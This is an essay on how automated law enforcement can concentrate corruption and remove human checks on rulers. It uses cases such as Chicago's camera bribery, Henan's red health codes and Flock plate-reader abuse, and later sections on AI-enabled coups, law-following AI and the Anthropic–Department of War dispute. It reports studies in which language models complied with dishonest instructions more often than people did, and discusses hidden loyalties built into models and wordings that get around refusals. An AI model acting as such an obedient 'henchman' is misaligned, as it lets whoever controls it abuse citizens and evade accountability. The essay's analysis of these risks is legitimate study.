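In 2003 Chicago chose a company to install cameras for ticketing drivers who ran red lights. John Bills, an assistant transportation commissioner, had a vote on the committee that assessed the bids. The criminal complaint against him, summarised by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois in *Retired Chicago Official Arrested On Federal Bribery Charge*, cited a former employee of Redflex, one of the bidders. The witness said that Redflex paid for Bills's hotel room in Los Angeles shortly after a meeting for bidders, and for his meals and drinks while the city was testing two rival systems, and that Bills let the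 witness know the rival was courting him too. The committee recommended Redflex in May 2003, and at a dinner to celebrate, Bills allegedly said it was "time to make good".

Redflex then hired Bills's friend Martin O'Malley as its customer liaison in the city. O'Malley's contract paid him more as the city added cameras, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former Redflex CEO Sentenced To 30 Months For Corruption*. He testified that he often put the money in envelopes and handed it to Bills over restaurant meals. He also bought a condominium in Arizona that Bills used as his own. It cost $177,000, according to the complaint.

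The programme grew from nothing to 384 cameras, and by 2010 it was the largest in the United States. The city paid Redflex about $124 million. O'Malley received about $2 million in salary, bonuses and commissions, some of which he passed on, so the arrangement cost Redflex about 1.6 per cent of what the city paid it.

The scheme was exposed because people talked. A competitor's complaint had already forced the city to cancel one contract it had awarded Redflex without competition. The Chicago Tribune began reporting on Redflex's ties to Bills in 2012, and the former employee helped the FBI. In January 2016 a jury convicted Bills on all 20 counts, including bribery, extortion, fraud and filing false tax returns. He was sentenced to ten years in prison and ordered to repay just over $2 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Former City of Chicago Transportation Official Sentenced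 to Ten Years for Corruption*. Redflex's former chief executive, Karen Finley, was sentenced to 30 months and O'Malley to six months.

The programme may have worked well as a barrier to roadside bribery, since nothing in the case suggests that Bills sold exemptions to drivers or that the cameras photographed cars that had stopped. But he sold influence over how many cameras Chicago had and who ran them. That influence affected every driver in the city and was worth more than anything a patrol officer could offer.

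After the scandal the city moved the contract to Xerox. Under Redflex, reviewers had rejected a ticket if the yellow light had lasted less than 3.0 seconds, but the city let Xerox accept 2.9. The change involved no bribery, but Chicago's inspector general found in October 2014 that it had produced about 77,000 extra tickets, worth some $7.7 million. The city went back to the old threshold.

### Henan: red codes for bank customers

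In 2022, officials in China used an automated system directly against people who had done nothing wrong. During the pandemic, residents carried a health code on their phones. A green code let them travel and enter public places, while a red code, meant for people who had the virus or had been close to someone who did, kept them out.

In April 2022 four small rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Depositors from around the country planned to travel to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money and protest outside the banking regulator. In June many found that their health codes had turned red. Some were already in the city, while others were at home hundreds of kilometres away and had only scanned a Zhengzhou code with their phones. One woman said the codes of four relatives registered at her address had turned red along with hers.

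Depositors complained online and to reporters, and within days *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported the accusation abroad. The city's disciplinary authorities investigated, and Sixth Tone reported the results in *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 446 of whom were in Zhengzhou. Feng Xianbin, a department director in the city's epidemic control body, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, had decided on this without authorisation and told three others to carry it out. One of the three headed a department for "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest, and another worked at the city's data bureau. Feng lost his post, Zhang was demoted, and the other three received lesser penalties.

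Five people stopped more than 1,300 from moving freely by changing entries in a database. The software worked correctly, showing on each phone the status that officials had entered. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the health code in this episode as a switch that officials could flip "for political convenience".

The punishments show that the officials faced some check, but a weak one. They were internal Party penalties, and a lawyer interviewed by Sixth Tone said legal liability was still undecided. The announcement did not explain how health officials got a list of bank customers, and several depositors found the report unconvincing. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that some depositors' codes turned red again about two weeks later, and that many said their codes went green as soon as they called the city's hotline. It remains unclear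 whether anyone above Feng knew.

### Flock: a search box for every officer

American licence-plate readers complicate the idea that automation moves corruption upwards, because they also give low-ranking police officers a new power. Flock Safety, the largest supplier, has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and they record 20 billion plate scans a month. An officer with a login can type in a plate number and see where the car has been, so one who wants to track a former girlfriend no longer has to follow her in person.

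The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. In 26 of those cases, investigators said the targets were wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet. The newspaper's count had reached at least 100 police employees by late September, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026). The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents, but these include camera errors and improper data sharing between agencies.

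How the cases surfaced matters as much as their number. The cases below are among the best documented, though several defendants deny the charges or have yet to answer them.

| Place and date | What the officer did or allegedly did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Niceville, Florida, October 2025 | Made 192 improper searches, some for a former partner; pleaded no contest | An internal audit |
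| Braselton, Georgia, November 2025 | The police chief searched for his ex-girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times | He told her; she went to court, and the case reached state investigators |
| Menasha, Wisconsin, January 2026 | Checked whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic | She complained to a different police department |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin, early 2026 | Made 179 searches for a partner and the partner's ex | The victims looked up their plates on a public website |
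| Albany, Georgia, July 2026 | Five officers misused the system | Flock's automatic audit tool flagged their searches |
| Georgetown, Indiana, July 2026 | Tracked his wife and a male acquaintance | A Washington Post reporter noticed odd patterns in public logs |
| Mooresville, North Carolina, August 2026 | Made 31 searches for her boyfriend's ex-wife | An internal audit |
| Indian River County, Florida, September 2026 | A sergeant searched for a partner hundreds of times | A reporter noticed odd patterns in public logs |

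Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that the safeguards work because investigators used the logs to catch offenders. A Flock investor called the number of cases infinitesimal. Flock has about 140,000 active users and featured in 46 of the Post's first 50 cases, or roughly one user in 3,000. That share is small, but it excludes anyone who wasn't caught.

Many police departments also weren't looking for misuse. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* (2026) found that internal investigations had uncovered only a few of its dozens of stalking cases, and that most emerged after victims went to the police. Audits played a part more often in the cases from the summer of 2026, after the scandal had become national news. The Post reports that only about one agency in four had switched on the automatic audit tool. Officers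 are supposed to give a reason for each search, but one in Norfolk, Virginia, repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed.

Rank makes the problem worse. In Braselton, the victim asked whom she could report a police chief to. A judge refused her a restraining order for lack of evidence, which she could not get because the chief's own department held the records. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief resigned after allegedly using the cameras to watch his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her too. In Milwaukee, prosecutors found that an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock had also misused it, and they charged the detective.

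Most of this is personal obsession rather than organised corruption, but the same searches can also be sold. In June 2026 police in Charlotte, North Carolina, arrested an officer for allegedly looking up an undercover investigator's car at the request of a drug suspect. A search like that is probably worth more to a criminal gang than a cancelled speeding ticket.

### The economics of enforcers who can be bought

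*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) examines how bribery weakens deterrence. An officer on a fixed salary gets nothing from the fines that drivers pay. If the fine is $200, any bribe under $200 leaves both the officer and the driver better off, and the law deters people only as much as the bribe does.

One answer is to make the job worth keeping. Suppose an officer earns w and could earn v elsewhere. Over some period the bribes on offer come to b, and there is a chance q that the employer will find out, in which case the officer loses both the job and the bribes. Honesty pays if

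w − v ≥ b(1 − q)/q

If an officer can take $1,000 in bribes and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the job has to pay $9,000 more than the officer could earn elsewhere to deter bribe-taking. If better records raise the chance of being caught to 50 per cent, an extra $1,000 is enough.

By this formula, automation should reduce corruption among junior staff in two ways. It shrinks b, because there are fewer meetings at which to offer a bribe, and it raises q, because computers keep logs. Higher pay by itself may do very little. Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in 2010, and *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, 2015) used records from long-distance truck journeys to study the effect. The police put more effort into collecting bribes and took more money. Becker and Stigler's model doesn't predict that increase, but it implies that a pay rise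 achieves little if officers are unlikely to get caught.

The sums are quite different for the transport official who chooses the cameras. If b is $250,000 and q is still 10 per cent, the city would have to pay a premium of $2.25 million to keep that official honest. This simple version leaves out prison, which adds to the penalty for being caught, but Bills faced that risk too and took the money for years. Automation also does little to raise q at this level, because a log of traffic offences doesn't record officials' private dealings.

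Becker and Stigler made the bolder suggestion of letting whoever catches an offender keep the fine. An enforcer who can collect a $200 fine from a driver won't accept a $50 bribe. A $200 bribe would deter the driver just as much as the fine, because the driver loses the same amount either way.

David Friedman's *Why Not Hang Them All?* (1999) explains what is wrong with paying enforcers like this. Friedman begins with a puzzle in Becker's theory of punishment. Because prison wastes much more than a fine does, a government that cared only about efficiency would take everything offenders owned before imprisoning anyone. He extends this logic to forced labour and the sale of executed prisoners' organs. His answer is that an efficient punishment gives someone else what the convicted person loses, and the recipient then profits from convictions whether or not the defendants are guilty, whereas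 a state that loses money on every prisoner has at least one reason not to imprison people unnecessarily.

In Becker's equation, b is the loss from punishment, not the bribe above. For an agency that keeps the fines, b is close to minus one instead of zero, because the agency gains every dollar that drivers pay.

Automation makes this temptation stronger because, with cameras and software, the extra cost of a ticket may be little more than postage. If three in ten people who receive a wrongful $200 fine pay rather than argue, each wrongful fine brings in $60 on average. This can happen without anyone planning it, as long as nobody hurries to fix a fault that makes money. The $100 tickets for a 2.9-second yellow light fit that description.

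Friedman's argument is incomplete because rulers want more than money, and the expense of punishment restrains officials who act out of fear less than those who act out of greed. Governments have imprisoned opponents at a loss for centuries, and the officials in Zhengzhou collected no fines from red health codes.

### When there is less corruption and when it is only concentrated

Automation can reduce total corruption even when some of it moves higher up. O'Malley received $2 million over about eight years, or about $250,000 a year, which is what 1,000 traffic officers would collect if each took $250 a year. Where police routinely demand roadside bribes, cameras bought through a corrupt contract could still leave drivers paying far less in bribes, so drivers might reasonably welcome the cameras.

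The total amount of money doesn't measure the difference in power, though. A thousand officers taking small bribes have no common purpose, and a driver who annoys one of them can take another road. A single person who controls the exemptions can protect all his friends at once or, as in Zhengzhou, stop a whole group of people from travelling.

The cases suggest that whether automation reduces corruption or moves it higher up depends on a few conditions. Andhra Pradesh did well partly because workers knew what they had earned and could tell whether it arrived. Gains are also more likely to last where the people being monitored cannot grant the exemptions, which was a difference between the teachers and the nurses. Neither the supplier nor the agency should earn more when penalties rise, as O'Malley did with every new camera. Where these conditions are not met, automation tends to replace many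 small bribes with a few large ones, or with favours that involve no money.

Outsiders also need some way to notice the corruption. A driver who pays a bribe knows about it and could complain, so petty corruption has thousands of witnesses, even where they are afraid to speak. Far fewer people see a change to a threshold, a contract or a list of exempt plates, and nobody is notified when the camera system skips an official's friend. In Chicago, a former employee of the company that paid the bribes knew about them, and in Henan, depositors could see that the health codes on their own phones had turned red.

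## Does replacing human officers remove a check on rulers?

The Chicago camera scheme came to light partly because a former employee of the supplier talked to the FBI. Rulers run the same risk on a larger scale. To lock up a thousand opponents, a president needs officers to find them, guards to hold them and clerks to process the paperwork. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly, warn the target or copy a document for a journalist. Most never will, but a ruler can't be sure how many might, and that doubt is sometimes enough to prevent an outrageous order.

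Tokson argues that automated policing weakens this check in three ways. An automated force takes fewer people to run, so a commander has fewer people to win over. In the extreme case, one person controlling the system could dominate an area without any human allies. Automated systems also follow orders more reliably than soldiers and police, who may hesitate to hurt peaceful protesters. And with fewer employees, fewer people might see an abuse and report it. Tokson applies this argument to local areas as well as whole countries. Powerful local sheriffs in the United States have a long history of corruption, and he expects automation to make that corruption worse.

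The red health codes in Zhengzhou were a small example of enforcement that needed fewer people. Five officials were enough to restrict the bank customers' movements, whereas detaining the same customers would have taken many police officers, some of whom might have had savings in the same banks.

The fewer people an operation needs, the more likely it is that all of them will obey. Suppose that each person has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is then 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of people. For 500 officers that is less than 1 per cent, but for 20 operators it is 82 per cent. In practice, an operation can survive a refusal or two, because a commander can send somebody else. Refusals also aren't independent. Officers who see their colleagues hold back find it easier to do the same, so reluctance can spread through a large force. It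 probably wouldn't spread among 20 operators whom the ruler had picked for their loyalty.

### Seoul, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The Assembly could end martial law by a majority vote, so the outcome depended on whether its members could meet. A military decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police closed the gates, and some members climbed the fence to get in.

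Staff and members barricaded the doorways and pushed soldiers back, and the soldiers did not fire. Tokson describes an opposition spokeswoman who grabbed a soldier's rifle. When he pulled it away and pointed it at her, she asked whether he wasn't ashamed, and he backed down. At about one in the morning, 190 members voted unanimously to lift martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn.

When South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick end of martial law both to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly. This is about the best evidence we can expect that reluctant officers can check a ruler. It isn't conclusive, because Yoon has maintained that he sent a small force to keep order and never meant to stop the National Assembly's vote, and because the police who shut the Assembly's gates did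 much of what their superiors asked.

A little more obedience would have been enough to change the result. The motion needed 151 votes in the 300-seat Assembly, so keeping out 40 of the 190 members would have defeated it. Electronic locks and a few patrol robots under the president's control might have done that without hurting anyone, and the spokeswoman's appeal to shame would have had no effect on them.

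### East Germany, where people mostly obeyed

Despite the example of Seoul, human officers are not a dependable safeguard. For four decades, East Germany found the many people it needed to do unjust things. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, notes that one per cent of the population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, on top of its full-time staff. In a country of about 16 million people, that is some 160,000 informants. Border guards also shot at people who tried to leave.

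On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed forces the government had assembled against them let them pass. The regime had much the same staff as the year before, but the crowd was larger, and people presumably expected the government to fall sooner.

Officers therefore seem most likely to refuse an order when it is sudden and flagrant, and when they doubt that the ruler will survive. They are much less likely to refuse routine work such as keeping files or checking permits. Automating routine work would eliminate fewer open refusals than automating the use of force, but it would still end the leniency of officers who quietly ignore violations.

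Rulers also had to spend money and effort to keep human officers obedient. Barak mentions that the KGB, the Soviet security service, went through several purges to ensure loyalty. A ruler with AI staff would not have to pay, watch or purge them.

### From policing to coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider the most extreme version of this argument, asking whether a handful of people could use AI to seize a country. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They identify three dangers: an institution's AI workforce might be loyal only to the institution's leader, someone who builds a system might give it a loyalty that is hard to detect, and a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

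Loyalty to a single leader is the danger that bears most directly on policing, because a president with a personally loyal police force wouldn't need a coup. *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, Wiblin's (2025) interview with Davidson, covers military coups, private armed forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. An elected leader could do this largely through law enforcement, by prosecuting opponents for real offences. Hidden loyalties matter too, since an engineer could build in an exemption that no auditor finds. Exclusive access to superhuman weapons design is less relevant to routine enforcement such as fines and tax audits.

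Barak thinks a government could do a lot of damage with far less capable systems. In his example, AI replaces the staff of the US tax agency, and the agency's leaders then investigate their political enemies on a large scale. He judged in 2026 that existing models could already do much of the agency's work, or were close to it. The government would not need robots, because it already has courts and police to enforce its tax demands.

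### Do machines obey more readily than people?

Köbis and colleagues tested this with small sums of money in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the basic task, participants rolled a die and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the number themselves. Others had a machine report for them and could set its goal anywhere between accuracy and profit. More than four-fifths of this group cheated, which they could do without telling the machine to lie.

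Some participants wrote instructions in ordinary language. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one who asked the machine to do the right thing but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Vague orders like this could be useful to officials. A minister who would never tell a police chief in writing to harass the opposition might be comfortable telling an AI system to minimise unrest.

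The researchers also compared how people and language models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3, responded to written instructions. When told to be completely dishonest in the die task, people complied about 40% of the time and GPT-4 more than 90%. In a second task, declaring income for tax, people complied about 25% of the time and GPT-4 about 60%. Explicitly banning cheating in the specific task made the models follow dishonest instructions less often but usually didn't stop them altogether. In a police system, whoever controlled the AI would probably write any such ban and could also delete it.

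These results only partly support Tokson's claim about obedience. Nobody in the experiments faced arrest, and the people who refused risked losing at most a small payment, whereas a police officer who refuses may lose their career. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026, which may refuse more often. A closer test would give current models a mix of proper and abusive police orders, some with the abuse hidden, and compare their answers with those of serving officers.

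Models do sometimes refuse government requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This was presumably the right outcome for a public health agency, but it also means that whoever trains or configures a model can remove its refusals.

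### Building machines that refuse illegal orders

Engineers could design automated enforcers to refuse some orders, though Tokson assumes they will obey. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should refuse illegal orders, above all when they do the work of government officials. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever this serves the person they work for and they are likely to get away with it. A henchman can look law-abiding most of the time, since it may obey some laws to avoid being caught breaking others.

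In earlier proposals of this kind, programmers would have translated a small set of legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read statutes and reason about them, and future agents could consult lawyers in hard cases. They care most that agents obey central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and would let them take some legal risks rather than require perfect obedience to every law. They suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent in government should first have to show that it follows the law. Suing afterwards is a weak remedy, because immunity often protects officials and the state.

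A law-following system would have had good reason to refuse in Seoul, since the president had no lawful power to stop the Assembly from voting. But it would have had to work this out within about two hours, despite a decree that looked like law and possibly instructions from the president's lawyers. The soldiers were in a similar position, and many seem to have simply held back. Engineers could make a machine hold back when the law is unclear, but a government that planned to abuse the machine probably wouldn't ask for that.

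The proposal offers much less protection when the law itself is unjust. O'Keefe and colleagues argue partly from the legitimacy of democratically enacted laws, but democracies sometimes enact unjust laws, and dictatorships enact many. A law-following agent might enforce a bad law more faithfully than the officers it replaced. East Germany's 1982 border law allowed guards, in some circumstances, to shoot at people to stop them from fleeing. After reunification, German courts convicted guards who had relied on it. A guard could have seen at the time that shooting an unarmed person for leaving the country was wrong, but a machine that applied the statute as written would have fired.

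A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law before giving the order. This takes time and usually happens in public, so opponents can organise against the change. Law-following AI would therefore obstruct a president who acts overnight, as Yoon did, more than it would obstruct a president with a loyal majority and several years to change the law.

An order can also be lawful in itself but part of an abuse. Barak points out that an AI agent ordered to audit someone might have no way of knowing that its superiors picked the person for political reasons. A human official "goes home, reads the news", and can work out the motive. In the imaginary town with a million recorded breaches, an agent that prosecutes one of the mayor's critics for a genuine parking offence breaks no rule that it can see. A model with access to the whole caseload might notice the pattern sooner than any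 clerk, but the controller decides what it can access.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic has tried to make its models refuse some requests that may be legal. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training. Anthropic argues there, much as Tokson does, that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's cooperation, and that AI could make those people unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

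Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether someone is gaining it through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever its instructions, including helping a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society.

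Claude may refuse to help with an abuse even when the law doesn't forbid it. But most requests that would help a corrupt official look nothing like a seizure of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude covers its general-access models, while US national security agencies have used a separate line called Claude Gov.

Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to replace every part of the human check. Claude may openly decline a task but not sabotage it. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to all but rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because it doesn't yet trust the model's judgement. This seems sensible while models still misread situations. Even so, if a police department replaced its staff with Claude, the model could refuse an order, but no one in the department would report it to a newspaper.

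Human officers each decide whether to obey an order, but copies of one AI model will usually respond to the same order in the same way. If the model refuses, the whole force refuses, which hardly ever happens with people. But a wording that gets around the refusal will probably work on every copy. In the abstract of *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would at least reduce this risk.

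### Anthropic and the Department of War

The most prominent dispute so far over such limits was about contract terms, not a model's refusal. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

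Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI can combine scattered records the government can legally buy into a full picture of anyone's life, and that this is legal only because the law has not caught up. If he is right, "all lawful uses" would include the surveillance that worried him, and a law-following agent would carry it out without objection. He also wrote that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

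The department's main reason was that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic in February 2026 that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and he later accused the company of trying to seize one. His under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also said the company's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. The company suggested this was a misunderstanding.

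Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use an emergency production law to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused the terms. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label.

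Courts have since ruled opposite ways under two different laws. On 27 August 2026 the federal court in northern California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The judge also noted that the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" on a new contract.

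On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority held that the law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. It reasoned that even if Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department needs new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government disliked.

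In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court was likely to agree, but it had not decided by late November, so one designation remained struck down and the other in force.

The limit in dispute was weaker than either side's public statements might suggest. The California court found that it was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the department was using Claude, so the company might never have found out if officials had used Claude to spy on Americans.

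The appeals court's reasoning could matter more in the future than the contract. If shaping a model so that it may deny a function counts as a supply chain risk regardless of motive, the government might also label a company a risk because its models refused abusive surveillance orders. The case involved no such refusal, so this is an inference. But Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the label.

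OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Barak writes that both parties understand the deal to exclude domestic mass surveillance, including analysis of bought data, and that OpenAI can keep its own safeguards and engineers in place. In an internal memo that a news site published, Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater". Barak agrees that much depends on the safeguards OpenAI builds, more than on the contract's wording.

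### Is a company's veto any better?

Hegseth's complaint deserves a serious answer even if his response to Anthropic was unlawful. Speaking for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects when a supplier the armed forces depend on reserves control over lawful military uses of its product. Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. And if one company can forbid the surveillance of Americans, another could forbid investigations of its own investors.

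In his conversation with Ball, Mounk called this a dilemma without a very good answer, because he wants neither the government nor a few private individuals to control technology this powerful. Ball would leave it in private hands under light regulation. He compared government ownership of AI to government ownership of every bank, which would let the government see and control all spending.

But refusing to help is a more limited power than giving orders. If a company won't let the police use its model for some purpose, they still have their human officers and other suppliers. Anthropic stated its two limits openly in negotiations and offered to help the department move to another supplier, so it behaved more like an official who resigns than one who seizes control. The arrangement Michael described would have been harder to defend, because company executives would have been approving individual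 uses during an operation.

The objection also becomes stronger as the government's alternatives disappear. A city that has dismissed its human tax inspectors can't do without the software for long, so its supplier could demand almost anything by threatening to withdraw it. Because a company's refusal is a single decision by a few executives, commercial pressure can reverse it. Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million and had already given up most of its restrictions before it refused to give up the last two. A company is therefore a poor substitute for thousands of officers who can refuse independently, even when its executives mean well.

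A legislature could ban the mass analysis of data about citizens, including data that the government has bought. A supplier that enforced the ban would be applying the law instead of its own policy, and a law-following agent would have a rule to follow. The ban would help against a minister who wanted to misuse the system, but not against a legislature that wanted the surveillance and was free to repeal the ban.

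## Does changing an unjust law depend on people being able to break it?

Until 2001, Minnesota had a sodomy law that made almost any gay relationship a crime. In 2013, the state legalised same-sex marriage. In *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013), the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike, who later helped create the messaging app Signal, argues that Minnesotans could approve of same-sex marriage only because same-sex couples had been breaking the law for years.

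He asks readers to imagine that police in Minnesota, Colorado and Washington had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s. Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana, and he doubts their voters would have done so if nobody had ever used it. He thinks people can only want what they know, so talking about another way of life is no substitute for seeing people live it.

Custers (2023), in *The right to break the law?*, turns this into a general theory by comparing legal change to evolution. Species adapt because their members differ and natural selection favours some differences over others. In a legal system, the variation comes from breaches, lenient officials and gaps in enforcement, and legislators and courts do the selecting. If technology holds everyone to an existing rule, lawmakers can miss the signs that the rule has become unfair. Custers accepts that most breaches,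 like most mutations, do no good, and that evolution favours whatever fits its surroundings, which may not be an improvement.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because mutations are undirected, whereas a legislature can invent a rule that nobody has tried or copy one from abroad. Whether it can change an unjust law without lawbreakers depends on what they contribute. They may teach the public something, find one another, win sympathy, start a court case, or give a jury the chance to show mercy.

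The answer also depends on whether the technology punishes people for breaking the law or prevents them from breaking it. *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (Rich, 2013) describes this as the difference between telling people they "shouldn't" do something and making it so they "can't".

### Learning what the forbidden thing is like

Marijuana fits Marlinspike's argument well, though not perfectly. Gallup polls in 2013 found that 38 per cent of American adults had tried it and 58 per cent wanted it to be legal. Even if everyone who had tried it supported legalisation, at least a third of the supporters had never tried it. Many of them had presumably seen friends or relatives smoke it without much harm, so a fairly small number of lawbreakers can inform many more voters.

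Some people would still break a law even if every offender were punished, and they could describe the experience afterwards. Peter Wildeblood, a British journalist, went to prison in 1954 for homosexual offences. He published a book about it the next year and gave evidence to the government committee that in 1957 recommended legalising sex between men in private. Parliament did so for England and Wales in 1967. But few people will accept prison to inform the public, and if every offence were prevented, nobody would have such an experience to describe.

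Voters may also remember life before a ban. Prohibition lasted only from 1920 to 1933, so most of the voters who ended it could remember buying a legal drink. Schneier's *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018) suggests that Prohibition might still be in force if American police had had modern surveillance in the 1920s, because they would have found every secret bar and people would have talked less about the ban's harms. Voters' memories of legal drinking make that seem doubtful. Voters have more to learn from lawbreakers when a ban is older than the voters, as sodomy laws were.

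### Groups that start in hiding

Schneier describes reform as a process in which people try something in private, find others who do the same, form a movement and finally change the law. The Mattachine Society, an early American gay rights group, followed this path. It began in Los Angeles in 1950, when every state outlawed sodomy, and its founders organised it in secret cells. By 1965 a branch in Washington was picketing the White House.

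A hidden movement like this survives only if it recruits members faster than the police arrest them. Suppose that 100 members bring in 20 newcomers a year. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of arrest each year, the group grows by about 19. If the chance is 20 per cent, the group stops growing, and fear would probably stop recruitment well before the risk got that high. Enforcement can therefore destroy a hidden movement while missing most offenders, so this is the most fragile route to reform.

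The effect of perfect prevention on a group depends on whether its members share more than the banned act. If nobody could smoke marijuana, there would be no marijuana smokers to organise against the ban. Under a perfectly enforced sodomy law, gay people would still exist and know what the law denied them, but they would find it much harder to recognise one another.

Schneier adds that surveillance can lead to more bans. People tolerate a lot of behaviour they disapprove of because they don't have to see it. Once they can see it, some will demand laws against it.

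### Breaking the law in the open

Civil disobedience works differently because the people who practise it want the authorities to notice. Martin Luther King wrote in 1963, from a jail in Birmingham, Alabama, that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do it "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to accept the penalty". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls similarly described civil disobedience as a non-violent appeal to the majority's sense of justice, in which protesters show their sincerity by accepting the punishment. Rawls had in mind a nearly just society, where the majority could be expected to listen.

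Guaranteed detection does little harm to protesters who break the law openly. In February 1960 police in Nashville, Tennessee, arrested about 80 students for sitting at whites-only lunch counters. The police would have learned nothing new from cameras, because the students weren't hiding. Many of the students refused to pay their fines and went to jail instead, and in May the city's shops began to serve black customers at the counters.

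The form of the punishment matters more. If a computer had taken the fines from the students' bank accounts, they could not have chosen jail, and people in Nashville would not have seen the police lock up polite young people for ordering lunch.

Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024), on the philosophy of government by algorithm, argues that governments have relied on most people obeying by choice because forcing everyone to obey is expensive. For that to work, they must publish their laws, and people must be able to break them. Lazar calls these "accidental virtues" of law because they protect dissent, though nobody designed them to. A system that watches and penalises everyone cheaply doesn't need people to obey by choice, so its rules can be secret. Lazar also thinks that people who could resist a government but choose not to are giving it a minimal kind of endorsement, and that obedience doesn't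 show this endorsement if they have no choice.

Lazar's extreme case is "Pre-Emptopolis", an imaginary city whose rulers have made every forbidden act impossible by design. Residents might not know which rules applied to them, and the rules could differ from person to person. They could gather to protest only if the rulers provided a place. A few skilled people might get around the controls, but Lazar doubts that this would help a movement, which needs large numbers of people in the same place. Online gatherings are a poor replacement, because protesters convince each other that they are serious by turning up in person, at some risk.

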